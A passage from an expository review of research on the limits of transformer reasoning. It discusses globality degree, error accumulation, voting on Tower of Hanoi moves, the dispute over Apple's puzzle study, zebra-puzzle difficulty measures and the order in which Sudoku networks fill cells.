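Sensitivity applies most naturally to strings of 0s and 1s. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for a wider range of problems, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must consider together to get any useful information about the answer, beyond what it can learn by counting how often each token occurs.

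One of their examples is a list of arrows between points. The arrows form either one large loop or two separate loops of half the size, and the question is whether a path connects two given points. A person could answer it by starting at one point and following the arrows. With 2n arrows in total, any n − 1 of them look the same in both cases, so a learner must combine at least n arrows to get any information about the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates once n reached 7, a list of only 14 arrows.

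Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the problem grows. They prove that learning fails for one version of the loop task, in which there is either one loop or three. The proof assumes that the network starts from random weights and trains on the average error over all possible examples, with limits on its size and training time.

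Giving the network room to write a chain of thought, without showing it what to write, did not help in this setting, and their proof of failure still applied. A network trained on examples that followed the arrows one by one learned the task easily. For parity, writing the running answers lowers the globality degree from the number of relevant digits to 2. Both tasks are hard because the learner cannot tell from the final answer which first step would be useful.

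But a network that has learned the steps may still fail on a longer chain. When Abbe and colleagues trained on paths of 6 arrows and tested on paths of 12, the network with ordinary written steps failed. They then hid every earlier step except the latest, so that the network had to learn a single update and repeat it, and the network could solve the longer paths. On parity, a network trained this way on at most 30 digits could handle 50 to 55, depending on the training run. The update computes the next state from the question and the previous state, as in Deng and colleagues' *z = f(z, x)*. The two groups reached the same design for different reasons. Abbe and colleagues wanted every step to be easy to learn and reusable at any length.

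These results may not apply directly to current language models, because a model already trained on millions of worked solutions does not start from random weights. If it already writes a sensible next step some of the time, rewarding correct final answers can help it do so more often.

### Finding the first mistake

That possibility is the starting point of *When Does In-Context Search Help?* by Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2022 parity paper. They study a model that attempts a solution, looks for its mistake, and tries again with the failed attempts still in its text. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in 70,000 tries. The comparison is between making separate attempts and learning from the failures:

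```
separate attempts:            about 1 / p^n tries
finding the first mistake:    about n · W tries
```

Here n is the number of steps, p is the chance of getting each one right, and W is the largest number of options at any step. The second line leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how reliably the model finds its mistakes. With 50 steps and five options at each, n · W is 250.

Marking a step as a mistake reduces the number of tries needed because it rules out every solution that begins with the same steps. Marking the third step of 50 rules out many solutions, while marking step 49 rules out very few. Wolf and colleagues proved that if the model detects mistakes only in the second half of an n-step solution, its chance of choosing the right first step does not improve during the first 2^(n/2) tries, or about 34 million tries for 50 steps. Detecting a mistake a few steps late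 is tolerable, but the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the delay.

The theorem assumes that the model always gives the right next step some minimum probability and that, after making the same early mistake several times, it has a reasonable chance of recognizing that mistake. It also assumes that the model makes marked steps less likely in later attempts and never resumes from a line of reasoning it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that real reasoning models break this last condition by going in loops, which accounts for many of their failures.

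They ran small tests of the other parts. Given arithmetic and equation-solving steps with one planted error, a 4-billion-parameter model sometimes identified the step with the error and sometimes chose a later one. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they estimated a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success before and after each self-correction. Most corrections made little difference, some reduced the chance, and a few raised it a lot. They used small models and present these results as a check on the general picture.

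Other work also suggests that the benefit of reflection depends on how accurately a model checks its steps. *Self-Verifying Reflection* (2025) proved that checking one's own steps improves results if the checker's errors stay within certain bounds. Its transformers, with only a few million parameters, matched large language models on Sudoku and multiplication. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, made them reflect more often without making their checks reliably more accurate. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared two popular methods of prompting a model to criticise and revise its answers with sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. With the same number of tokens, repeated sampling did better for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts this result for models that cannot find their early mistakes,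 although Mirzaei's comparison doesn't show that this inability was the cause.

### Hard problems with small latent spaces

In all these accounts, as in Deng and colleagues' own, intermediate steps missing from the training data matter a great deal. Deng and colleagues' learner with a book of solved Sudokus is much like Wies and colleagues' network trained without the intermediate answers. The theory of sequential steps also supports Deng and colleagues' choice of a network that updates its state many times.

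The disagreement is about why the missing steps cause trouble. For a list of n shuffles, the latent variables are the n − 1 rows of cups between the start and the finish. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so there are 120^n possible lists of shuffles but only 120^(n−1) possible sequences of intermediate rows. The latent space is smaller than the observation space, and each list has one correct sequence when the solver works from left to right. The latent-space claim is therefore false for this problem, yet a single forward pass still cannot solve long lists if the conjecture about TC0 holds. The latent-space claim is also false for parity. The last running parity is the answer, so only n − 1 are hidden, and these have 2^(n−1) possible sequences, compared with 2^n possible strings.

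The claim that steps depend on one another fits these tasks better, since changing the first shuffle changes every later row and flipping the first digit changes every running parity. But small networks learned both tasks well once they could write down each step and use it for the next. The dependence makes a task hard when a network has to work through all the steps in one pass or discover them from the final answer.

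Wolf and colleagues' theory comes closest to supporting the latent-space claim, because a model that retries blindly faces a set of possible solutions that grows exponentially with their length. But the number of tries it needs still depends on what it can learn from a failed attempt. For two problems with equally large spaces, a model could need 250 tries if it can find its first mistake and many millions if it can't.

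## A rival explanation: errors that accumulate and patterns that are memorised

A single attempt at Wolf and colleagues' 50-step solution nearly always fails, and nothing in that calculation requires a large latent space or tight links between steps. The solution only has to be long. If a model makes an error on each step with probability e, its chance of getting through n steps is:

```
chance of no error = (1 − e)^n
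```

An error rate of 1% leaves a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps correctly and about one chance in 23,000 of finishing 1,000. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula to calculate how long a task can get before a model fails half the time. That length is about 69 steps with a 1% error rate and about 693 with a 0.1% error rate. A model whose accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9% therefore looks barely improved on a short test, but it can finish tasks about ten times as long.

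The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues note that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

The formula also applies to unrelated steps, such as 100 separate sums that must all be right for the test to be passed. An all-or-nothing score on Sudoku could therefore fall as the number of blanks grows even if no cell affected any other, so falling scores on larger puzzles are weak evidence that reasoning is hard because the steps depend on one another.

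### Errors that lead to more errors

To test whether real errors follow the formula, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out its steps. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point.

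Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. To look for another cause, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked only whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, so an old mistake did not count twice. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, got worse when it contained some.

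Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The errors depend on one another, but the task doesn't cause this, since adding 12 to a wrong total is no harder than adding it to a right one.

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to answer correctly, not just to continue the text. Another is that the chat record left out their earlier chains of thought, so they started each turn afresh.

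Models could also do much more in one turn when they wrote out their reasoning. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in every 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so the test is weak evidence about steps that have to happen in sequence.

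### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to complete the twenty-disk puzzle without an error.

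Their system makes a new call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the resulting positions, which go into the next prompt.

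For every move the system collects several answers and accepts one when it is three votes ahead of any other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all its wrong answers agree. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability:

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

Meyerson and colleagues saw error rates of roughly one in 1,000 when the model's responses were short. At that rate, a single run would probably fail within a few thousand moves. But if an answer had to lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong one would win only about once in a billion moves, and the system would solve the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. The system also throws away answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

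Splitting the task works because the model needs only the disk positions and the previous move to choose the next one. The vote can then remove an error before it affects anything else.

This result is a problem for the dependence claim, because the states in Hanoi depend closely on one another. If we know every arrangement but one in the shortest solution, we can work out the missing one, and a single wrong move disrupts everything after it. A short and complete description of the current state made those links manageable. Hiding every written step except the latest helped Abbe and colleagues' network on parity in a similar way.

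But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so they tested whether a model could carry out a plan, not find one. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split up this way. In Sudoku, each round of propagation needs only the grid and the lists of possible digits. A solver that has to guess also needs a record of its guesses and a way to choose the next one.

### The same mistake every time

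Voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. On move 10,241 of the twenty-disk run, the right answer won only after 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14, at the bottom, for the top one.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces stand on opposite sides of an empty space and must swap sides. A piece can slide forward into the space or jump over one piece of the other colour to reach it, and the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models were nearly always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few.

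With voting, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting solved every puzzle with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. Accumulating errors cannot explain this pattern if every move carries the same risk of error, because the puzzle with 16 takes 288 moves and the one with 15 takes only 255.

The links between the moves cannot fully explain the failures either, since different models failed on largely different moves of the same puzzle. Asking for eight moves at once whenever the votes for a single move disagreed, and combining forecasts that started from neighbouring positions, raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 pieces a side from zero to 100%. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a wrong move may look fine alone but lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then detect and correct. This gives some support to Deng and colleagues' case for revision, because the model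 did better when it predicted a step together with the steps that followed.

### Solutions remembered from training

A model might also solve a long problem by matching it to solutions it saw in training. It would then fail on unfamiliar problems, whatever the structure of their hidden steps. The best-known early version of this argument is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which represented solutions to multiplication, zebra puzzles and an optimisation problem as graphs of small steps. Models fine-tuned on such problems tended to succeed when the training examples contained the same fragments of working, and they did badly on problems larger than those in training. GPT-4, then the leading model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. *Faith and Fate* also argued that errors in single steps compound, so it combined both explanations.

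Later models can go well beyond that. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini split each multiplication problem into smaller ones and vote on the pieces. It got every five-digit problem right and 95% of the six-digit ones.

A direct way to test for memorised answers is to change a small detail of a logic puzzle that alters its solution. Knights and knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, suit this test well. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ben can't be a knight, because then Ann would be a knight who had lied. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If only Ben's statement is changed, to "Exactly one of us is a knight," then Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight, and a model that recalled the original answer would get both people wrong.

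In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models further on puzzles of this kind. The models solved almost all the training puzzles but struggled with slightly altered versions. The training also made them better at puzzles they had not seen, so they had learned something more general as well as memorising answers.

The reversal of both answers illustrates the dependence claim well, since changing one statement affects everyone in the puzzle. But the altered puzzle is no harder than the original for a model that works through it from the beginning. The reversal matters only if the model starts from the old solution and has to revise it.

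Some researchers still think memory explains much of what reasoning models do. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought helps mainly by making the right material easier to retrieve. A model that solves an open mathematics problem, as OpenAI's did in May 2026, cannot have retrieved the whole solution. It could still have combined familiar pieces, but most human proofs also do this, so this version of the argument is hard to test.

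### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

In June 2025, newspapers began covering the question of whether models reason or remember. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple, worried that models might have seen the questions in standard mathematics tests during training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase while keeping the rules the same: Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

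In River Crossing, actors and their agents must all cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with non-reasoning versions of the first two for comparison. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move. The non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to around zero.

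| Puzzle | Roughly where reasoning models collapsed | Fewest moves needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 255 |
| Checkers Jumping | 4 pieces a side | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

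Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had measured the wrong thing. Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of the comment, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was meant as "obvious satire". Some of its objections were still serious, including that a full list of Hanoi moves becomes extremely long. Lawsen quoted a model that had stopped partway through "to avoid making this too long", and reported that several models could write a short program to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle.

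Lawsen himself, though, estimated that the models' 64,000-token limit left room for 12 or 13 disks, well above the number at which they failed. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than 12 disks and noted that the models made illegal moves long before they reached the token limit. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. The researchers also said that the models had probably seen the programs in training, and that writing one did not show that the models could carry out the steps.

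A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggests that length was not the only problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current disk positions before each request. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

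Meyerson and colleagues succeeded with twenty disks by using voting and supplying a rule that determines each move from the one before. Shojaee and colleagues also tried giving models a method for Hanoi, and it made little difference, but their method was recursive. To move eight disks, the model first has to move seven, then the largest, then the seven again, and each move of seven breaks down in the same way, so the model has to keep track of several unfinished tasks at once. Their method for Checkers Jumping was a general search with backtracking, so the model still had to find the right moves itself. These results show that the models struggled with two particular methods, but don't establish that they can't follow algorithms at all.

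Lawsen's other main objection, which was correct, was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The original tests had therefore counted models as failing at an impossible task. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but replied that their conclusion did not depend on them, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

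By 2026, the models in the study were out of date. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk of training that has been absent since GPT-5.5, and that it would be interesting to revisit them.

### A hundred moves in Hanoi, four across the river

The comparison between Hanoi and River Crossing matters most for Deng and colleagues' argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100 in the ten-disk tower, but around move 4 in River Crossing. It almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair crossing, which takes 11.

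A single error rate cannot account for both the Hanoi and River Crossing results. The formula could fit them with rates of about 1% per move in Hanoi and 25% in River Crossing, but it wouldn't explain why the rates differ. The latent-space claim would predict more errors in Hanoi, since, as Shojaee and colleagues note, an 11-move crossing has far fewer sequences to search than a 255-move tower.

Tight dependence looks like a more promising explanation. With three actor-agent pairs and a boat for two, there are 21 possible groups for the first crossing, and only nine are legal. For example, two agents cannot cross together, because they would leave their actors on the bank with the third agent. For each group, the solver has to check the boat and both banks. In Hanoi, by contrast, the first move can only involve the smallest disk, which has two places to go, and a simple rule determines every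 later move. Lawsen similarly argues that each move in Hanoi requires only a trivial decision.

However, the dependence claim doesn't quite describe this difference, because the steps in Hanoi are already as tightly linked as they can be. River Crossing seems harder because the solver has to consider more conditions before choosing a move, which the formula for dependence does not measure.

Another explanation from Shojaee and colleagues is that River Crossing puzzles with more than a few pairs are probably rarer online than Hanoi, so the models had seen fewer examples of them. This is plausible because Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, but the researchers did not measure how often either puzzle appeared in the training data.

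Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results on solvable crossing puzzles help separate the two explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which requires nearly 200 crossings, but struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat. Full solutions for 100 pairs are presumably rare online, so familiarity with the exact puzzle is unlikely to explain its success.

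The boat for four allows a much simpler method. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across. Actors always stay with their agents, so the method never breaks the safety rule. With three seats, the solver has to split pairs and check who is left with whom. In this one puzzle, tight constraints seem to have mattered more than length or rarity, although Gemini could have learned the simple method from smaller examples.

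The model's training mattered too. Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which can take at most three pairs across. That version includes the 11-move crossing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve, and its constraints were equally tight for both models.

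## Does the number of possible solution paths explain the difficulty?

Although a model's training matters, some puzzles may be harder than others for any solver, including people, conventional programs and language models. If so, a measurement of the puzzle alone should predict which puzzles models fail to solve. The latent-space claim suggests measuring the number of possible solution paths. The ZebraLogic puzzles come with two other measurements.

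### Two ways to measure a zebra puzzle

Lin and colleagues made 1,000 zebra puzzles, 40 in each of 25 sizes, ranging from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. For each puzzle, they started with a finished arrangement, listed clues that fitted it, and removed clues as long as the puzzle still had only one solution.

The researchers measured each puzzle's search space, which is the number of possible arrangements before considering the clues. They also ran Z3, a widely used program for solving logical constraints, and averaged its number of conflicts over 32 runs. A conflict occurs when the values Z3 has tried lead to a contradiction and it has to backtrack. An average of zero usually means that a solver can get from the clues to the answer without guessing.

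A puzzle can be high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose the clues to a six-by-six puzzle directly stated every attribute of every person, such as where they live and what they drink. The search space would still contain about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements, because it depends only on the puzzle's size, but Z3 would have no conflicts. A much smaller puzzle with indirect clues could cause several.

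| Arrangements before the clues | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 billion or more | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

These scores date from February 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all four. The o1 scores are the best of three runs. At the time, most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10 million arrangements or produced more than about 20 conflicts in Z3.

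Larger puzzles tend to have more arrangements, more conflicts and more cells to fill, so we can't tell from the table which of these made them hard. There is some evidence that conflicts contribute to the difficulty. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per conflict, and the amount of reasoning levelled off above about 30 conflicts. The 3-SAT network that Pan and colleagues built also needed far less working than the number of possible assignments would suggest.

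The size of the search space is the wrong measure for testing the latent-space claim, because it counts possible answers, which Deng and colleagues place in the observation space. The number of conflicts comes closer to measuring what they mean by the latent space, since a wrong guess appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the solver. In the table's third row, o1 solved 78% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 2.5%. On average, o1-preview wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o before answering. Letting GPT-4o try each puzzle 128 times made up for only part of this difference. At least one attempt was right for 49% of the puzzles in the third row, but for only 7% of the largest ones.

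### Copying nine digits

The appendix to the 2025 argument counts S · n! solution paths for a puzzle with n blanks and S solutions. Suppose a form has nine blanks, with the digit to write printed beside each one. It has one correct solution and can be filled in in 9! orders, so the formula gives 362,880 paths, the same number as for the 4×4 Sudoku. A child could fill in a form like this with 64 blanks, even though it has about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ paths, as many as a seventeen-clue Sudoku.

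The number of possible paths therefore can't identify a hard task by itself. Deng and colleagues could reply that the digits on the form are independent of one another, whereas their second hypothesis requires the hidden steps to depend closely on one another. That is reasonable, but it means that this dependence explains the difficulty and the number of paths adds nothing to the explanation.

Most of the paths are also interchangeable. What a solver can do next depends on which cells it has filled, not the order in which it filled them. Each of the nine blanks is either filled or empty, so the grid has only 2⁹ = 512 possible states on the way to the solution, and all 362,880 orders pass through them. With 64 blanks, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, which is still a huge number but about 10⁷⁰ times smaller than the number of orders.

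A solver needs only one order that works, and having more of them makes its job easier. In the 4×4 puzzle, a solver that uses only naked singles and never guesses can fill the blanks in 35,344 of the 362,880 possible orders, or just under 10%. (That is more than the 576 counted earlier because the solver can now start on the second round before finishing the first.) If it took the blanks in a random order, about nine times out of ten it would reach a cell it couldn't yet work out. If it also used hidden singles, it could fill the blanks in any order.

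Deng and colleagues describe the usable orders as those that follow fixed rules about which cells must come before which. Sudoku allows more orders than that. For example, the 2 in row 2, column 4 is forced once the solver has written either the 4 above it or the 4 to its left, so neither particular 4 has to come before the 2.

### Can there be more hidden values than puzzles?

The latent-space claim might be stronger if it referred to the lists of possible digits instead of the orders. But if the seven clues stay in the same cells, at most 4⁷ = 16,384 of the roughly 38 billion combinations of lists for the nine blanks can occur, because there are only that many ways to choose the clues' digits, and each choice leads to one set of lists.

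The same reasoning applies to anything a fixed procedure computes from the clues, including a complete record of the lists after every round. A fixed procedure gives one result for each puzzle, so if there are more hidden values than puzzles, the extra ones must come from something else. They could come from guessing, because a solver that guesses could reach the same solution through different wrong guesses. They may also come from different derivations of the same digit. For example, a solver can find the 1 in the bottom right corner as a naked single or a hidden single.

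The best reply to this argument is that it ignores the computation involved. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the apparent paradox behind it. In standard information theory, applying a fixed procedure to data can't add information. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from little more than the rules of each game to play better than any human, and mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms they already know.

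Their solution is to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing time. Suppose you want to send someone a set of data X as briefly as possible. You could send a program P that predicts the data, followed by whatever the program fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues look for the program P* that makes the total shortest, among all programs that run within a time limit T:

```
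P* minimises |P| + E[log2(1 / P(X))]

epiplexity           = |P*|
time-bounded entropy = E[log2(1 / P*(X))]
```

|P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to fill in what the program fails to predict. Epiplexity is the amount of structure an observer can extract from the data in the time allowed, and time-bounded entropy is the amount that still looks random.

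The 4×4 Sudoku roughly illustrates this. The clues determine all nine blanks, so an observer with unlimited time would have no uncertainty. An observer with time only to list the possible digits for each blank at the start still faces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 combinations. One round of filling forced cells reduces these to three, and a second leaves one. In this sense, an answer can be determined but still unknown, and Deng and colleagues are right that a unique solution doesn't make a problem simple.

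However, the amount that remains unknown depends on the observer's computing time, while S · n! is the same for everyone. One of Finzi and colleagues' theorems also shows that a problem can be hard without a large latent space. It concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from random digits. Cryptographers widely believe that such generators exist. If a generator turns k bits into n bits, the string contains only k bits of information for an observer with unlimited time, but its time-bounded entropy is almost n for any observer limited to polynomial time. The only hidden variable is the seed. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit string, there are far fewer seeds than possible strings, but an efficient observer still can't recover the seed from the string.

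An ordinary Sudoku is not like this, since a conventional program solves it in about a millisecond. Only an observer with much tighter limits, such as a network with a fixed number of layers, would be unable to find the answer. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference between a fixed depth and the variable depth that a chain of thought allows may matter for machine learning. The best defence of the latent-space claim therefore relies on the rival explanation that transformers perform too few steps in sequence.

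### The same puzzles in a different order

The order of learning also matters when an observer has limited computing power. With unlimited time, the observer would get the same total information from learning A and then B as from learning B and then A. Finzi and colleagues point out that language models learn English better from left to right than from right to left.

Shah and colleagues trained Sudoku networks on different orders of filling in the cells. The network trained on a conventional solver's order did far better than the one trained on a fixed order, and a third, trained on random orders, solved only about 1% of the puzzles. The researchers then let the network trained on the solver's order keep several partial solutions at once and continue with the most probable. This raised its accuracy from 87.18% to 91.36% with three partial solutions and to 94.21% with five. The puzzles had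 at least 50 blanks, which could be filled in at least 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, yet keeping five partial solutions corrected more than half of the failures.

These networks had to learn an order during training. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) used the same puzzles to test masked diffusion models, which can fill blanks in any order. Such a model is trained to predict the digits in randomly hidden cells. To solve a puzzle, it predicts every blank, keeps one or a few predictions, and repeats with those digits filled in.

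A model that predicted every blank perfectly would do equally well whatever order it filled them in. Real models don't, partly because some of the predictions they train on are extremely hard. Kim and colleagues showed that for some simple kinds of data, and assuming certain conjectures from statistical physics, no efficient method can make many of these predictions. But a model may avoid the hard predictions by starting with easier cells.

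When the network filled in the cells in a random order, it solved 6.88% of the Sudokus. When it started with the cell whose most likely digit had the highest probability, it solved 18.51%. When it started with the cell that had the largest gap between its two most likely digits, it solved 89.49%. For example, suppose the network gives one cell a 50% chance of being 3 and a 48% chance of being 7, and gives another a 45% chance of being 5 and about 7% for each other digit. The highest-probability rule picks the first cell, even though 3 and 7 are almost equally likely there. The largest-gap rule picks the second cell, where 5 is far more likely than any other digit.

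The network, the puzzles and the number of possible orders were the same in all three tests. This is strong evidence that the number of orders did not cause most of the failures.

The network had only 6 million parameters and was never trained in which cells to fill first, but with the gap rule it beat the 42-million-parameter transformer that had learned the solver's order. Choosing easy cells first also helped on harder Sudokus, which require guessing or strategies that the training puzzles never needed. The network solved 49.88% of these with the gap rule, compared with 3.62% when it filled cells in random order.

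*Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models* (2025) describes a similar effect with Sudokus drawn as images of handwritten digits. A standard diffusion model, which removes noise from the whole image at once, solved almost none of the hard puzzles. A model that started with the cells it could predict with the most certainty solved more than half.

### Learning which cell to fill next

Later studies trained a second, much smaller network to choose the cell. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) trained one with about 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the main network's total, to prefer cells where the main network was likely to be right. *Scheduling Thoughts* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with a main network of 1 billion parameters, rewarding orders in which that network gave the correct digits high probabilities.

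Xu and colleagues ran into the same n! that appears in Deng and colleagues' count. The probability of producing a solution x is a sum over every order σ:

```
P(x) = Σ v(σ | x) · p(x | σ)
```

Here v(σ | x) is the probability of choosing that order, and p(x | σ) is the probability that the main network gets every digit right in that order. With n blanks the sum has n! terms, far too many to compute. Deng and colleagues mean this kind of sum when they say that a learner has to add up many latent values. Xu and colleagues avoided computing it by sampling some orders and increasing the average log-probability of the solution along them. This average can never exceed log P(x). So the number of orders makes the exact probability hard to calculate, but the network could learn a good order without it.

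*Where-to-Unmask* (2026) tested orders chosen with knowledge of the correct answer. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) compared diffusion models with networks that fill the grid from left to right. The table gives the percentage of Sudokus that each study's networks solved.

| Study | Fixed order | Random order | Solver's or expert's order | Best rule based on the network's confidence | Learned order | Order chosen using the answer |
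|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 7.2 | about 1 | 87.18 | – | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | – | 6.88 | – | 89.49 | – | – |
| Mohamud and colleagues | – | 7.33 | – | 91.53 | 93.75 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | – | 62.7 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 91.8 | – |
| He and colleagues | 5.5 | 12.1 | – | 80.2 | – | – |
| *Where-to-Unmask* | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 99.5 |

The networks and some of the puzzles differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. In every row, a well-chosen order did far better than a random one, although the number of possible orders stayed the same.

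No real solver could use the orders in the last column, because choosing them requires knowing where the network's prediction is correct. Still, Mohamud and colleagues' 100% result shows that every test puzzle had at least one order in which their network could solve it. The network failed on some puzzles because it didn't find such an order.

An order that works well for a person may not be the best one for a network. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an order designed by human experts did better than a random one, but worse than ordering by the network's confidence and much worse than the learned order. Further training along the learned orders raised accuracy from 91.8% to 97.5%.

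Order mattered much less in 3-SAT than in Sudoku. Mohamud and colleagues' network solved 87.23% of the 3-SAT puzzles in random order, 89.00% in the learned order, and 93.90% when the order was chosen using the known answer. A 3-SAT puzzle with n variables also has n! possible orders, so the formula gives no reason to expect this difference. One possible explanation is that a 3-SAT puzzle can have many solutions, so an early choice is less likely to rule them all out. In that case, more solutions would make the puzzle easier while also making S · n! larger.

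### When a good order is not enough

One of Shah and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the diffusion experiments. At every step of a test puzzle, they gave the network trained on random orders the position of the cell the solver would fill next. Its accuracy on individual cells rose by only about 3 percentage points, to 54.57%. Kim and colleagues' network had also trained on randomly chosen blanks, but a good order at test time was enough for it to succeed.

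Experiments by He and colleagues suggest a reason. A diffusion model predicts all the blanks together, and its prediction for one cell can draw on its unfinished predictions for the others. An ordinary language model predicts only the next token. When they trained a left-to-right network to predict all the later cells but still keep only the next prediction, its accuracy on Sudoku rose from 5.5% to 53.6%, even though it filled the cells in the same fixed order as before. In the opposite test, they prevented the blanks in a diffusion model from exchanging information, and its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% even though it could still choose its own order.

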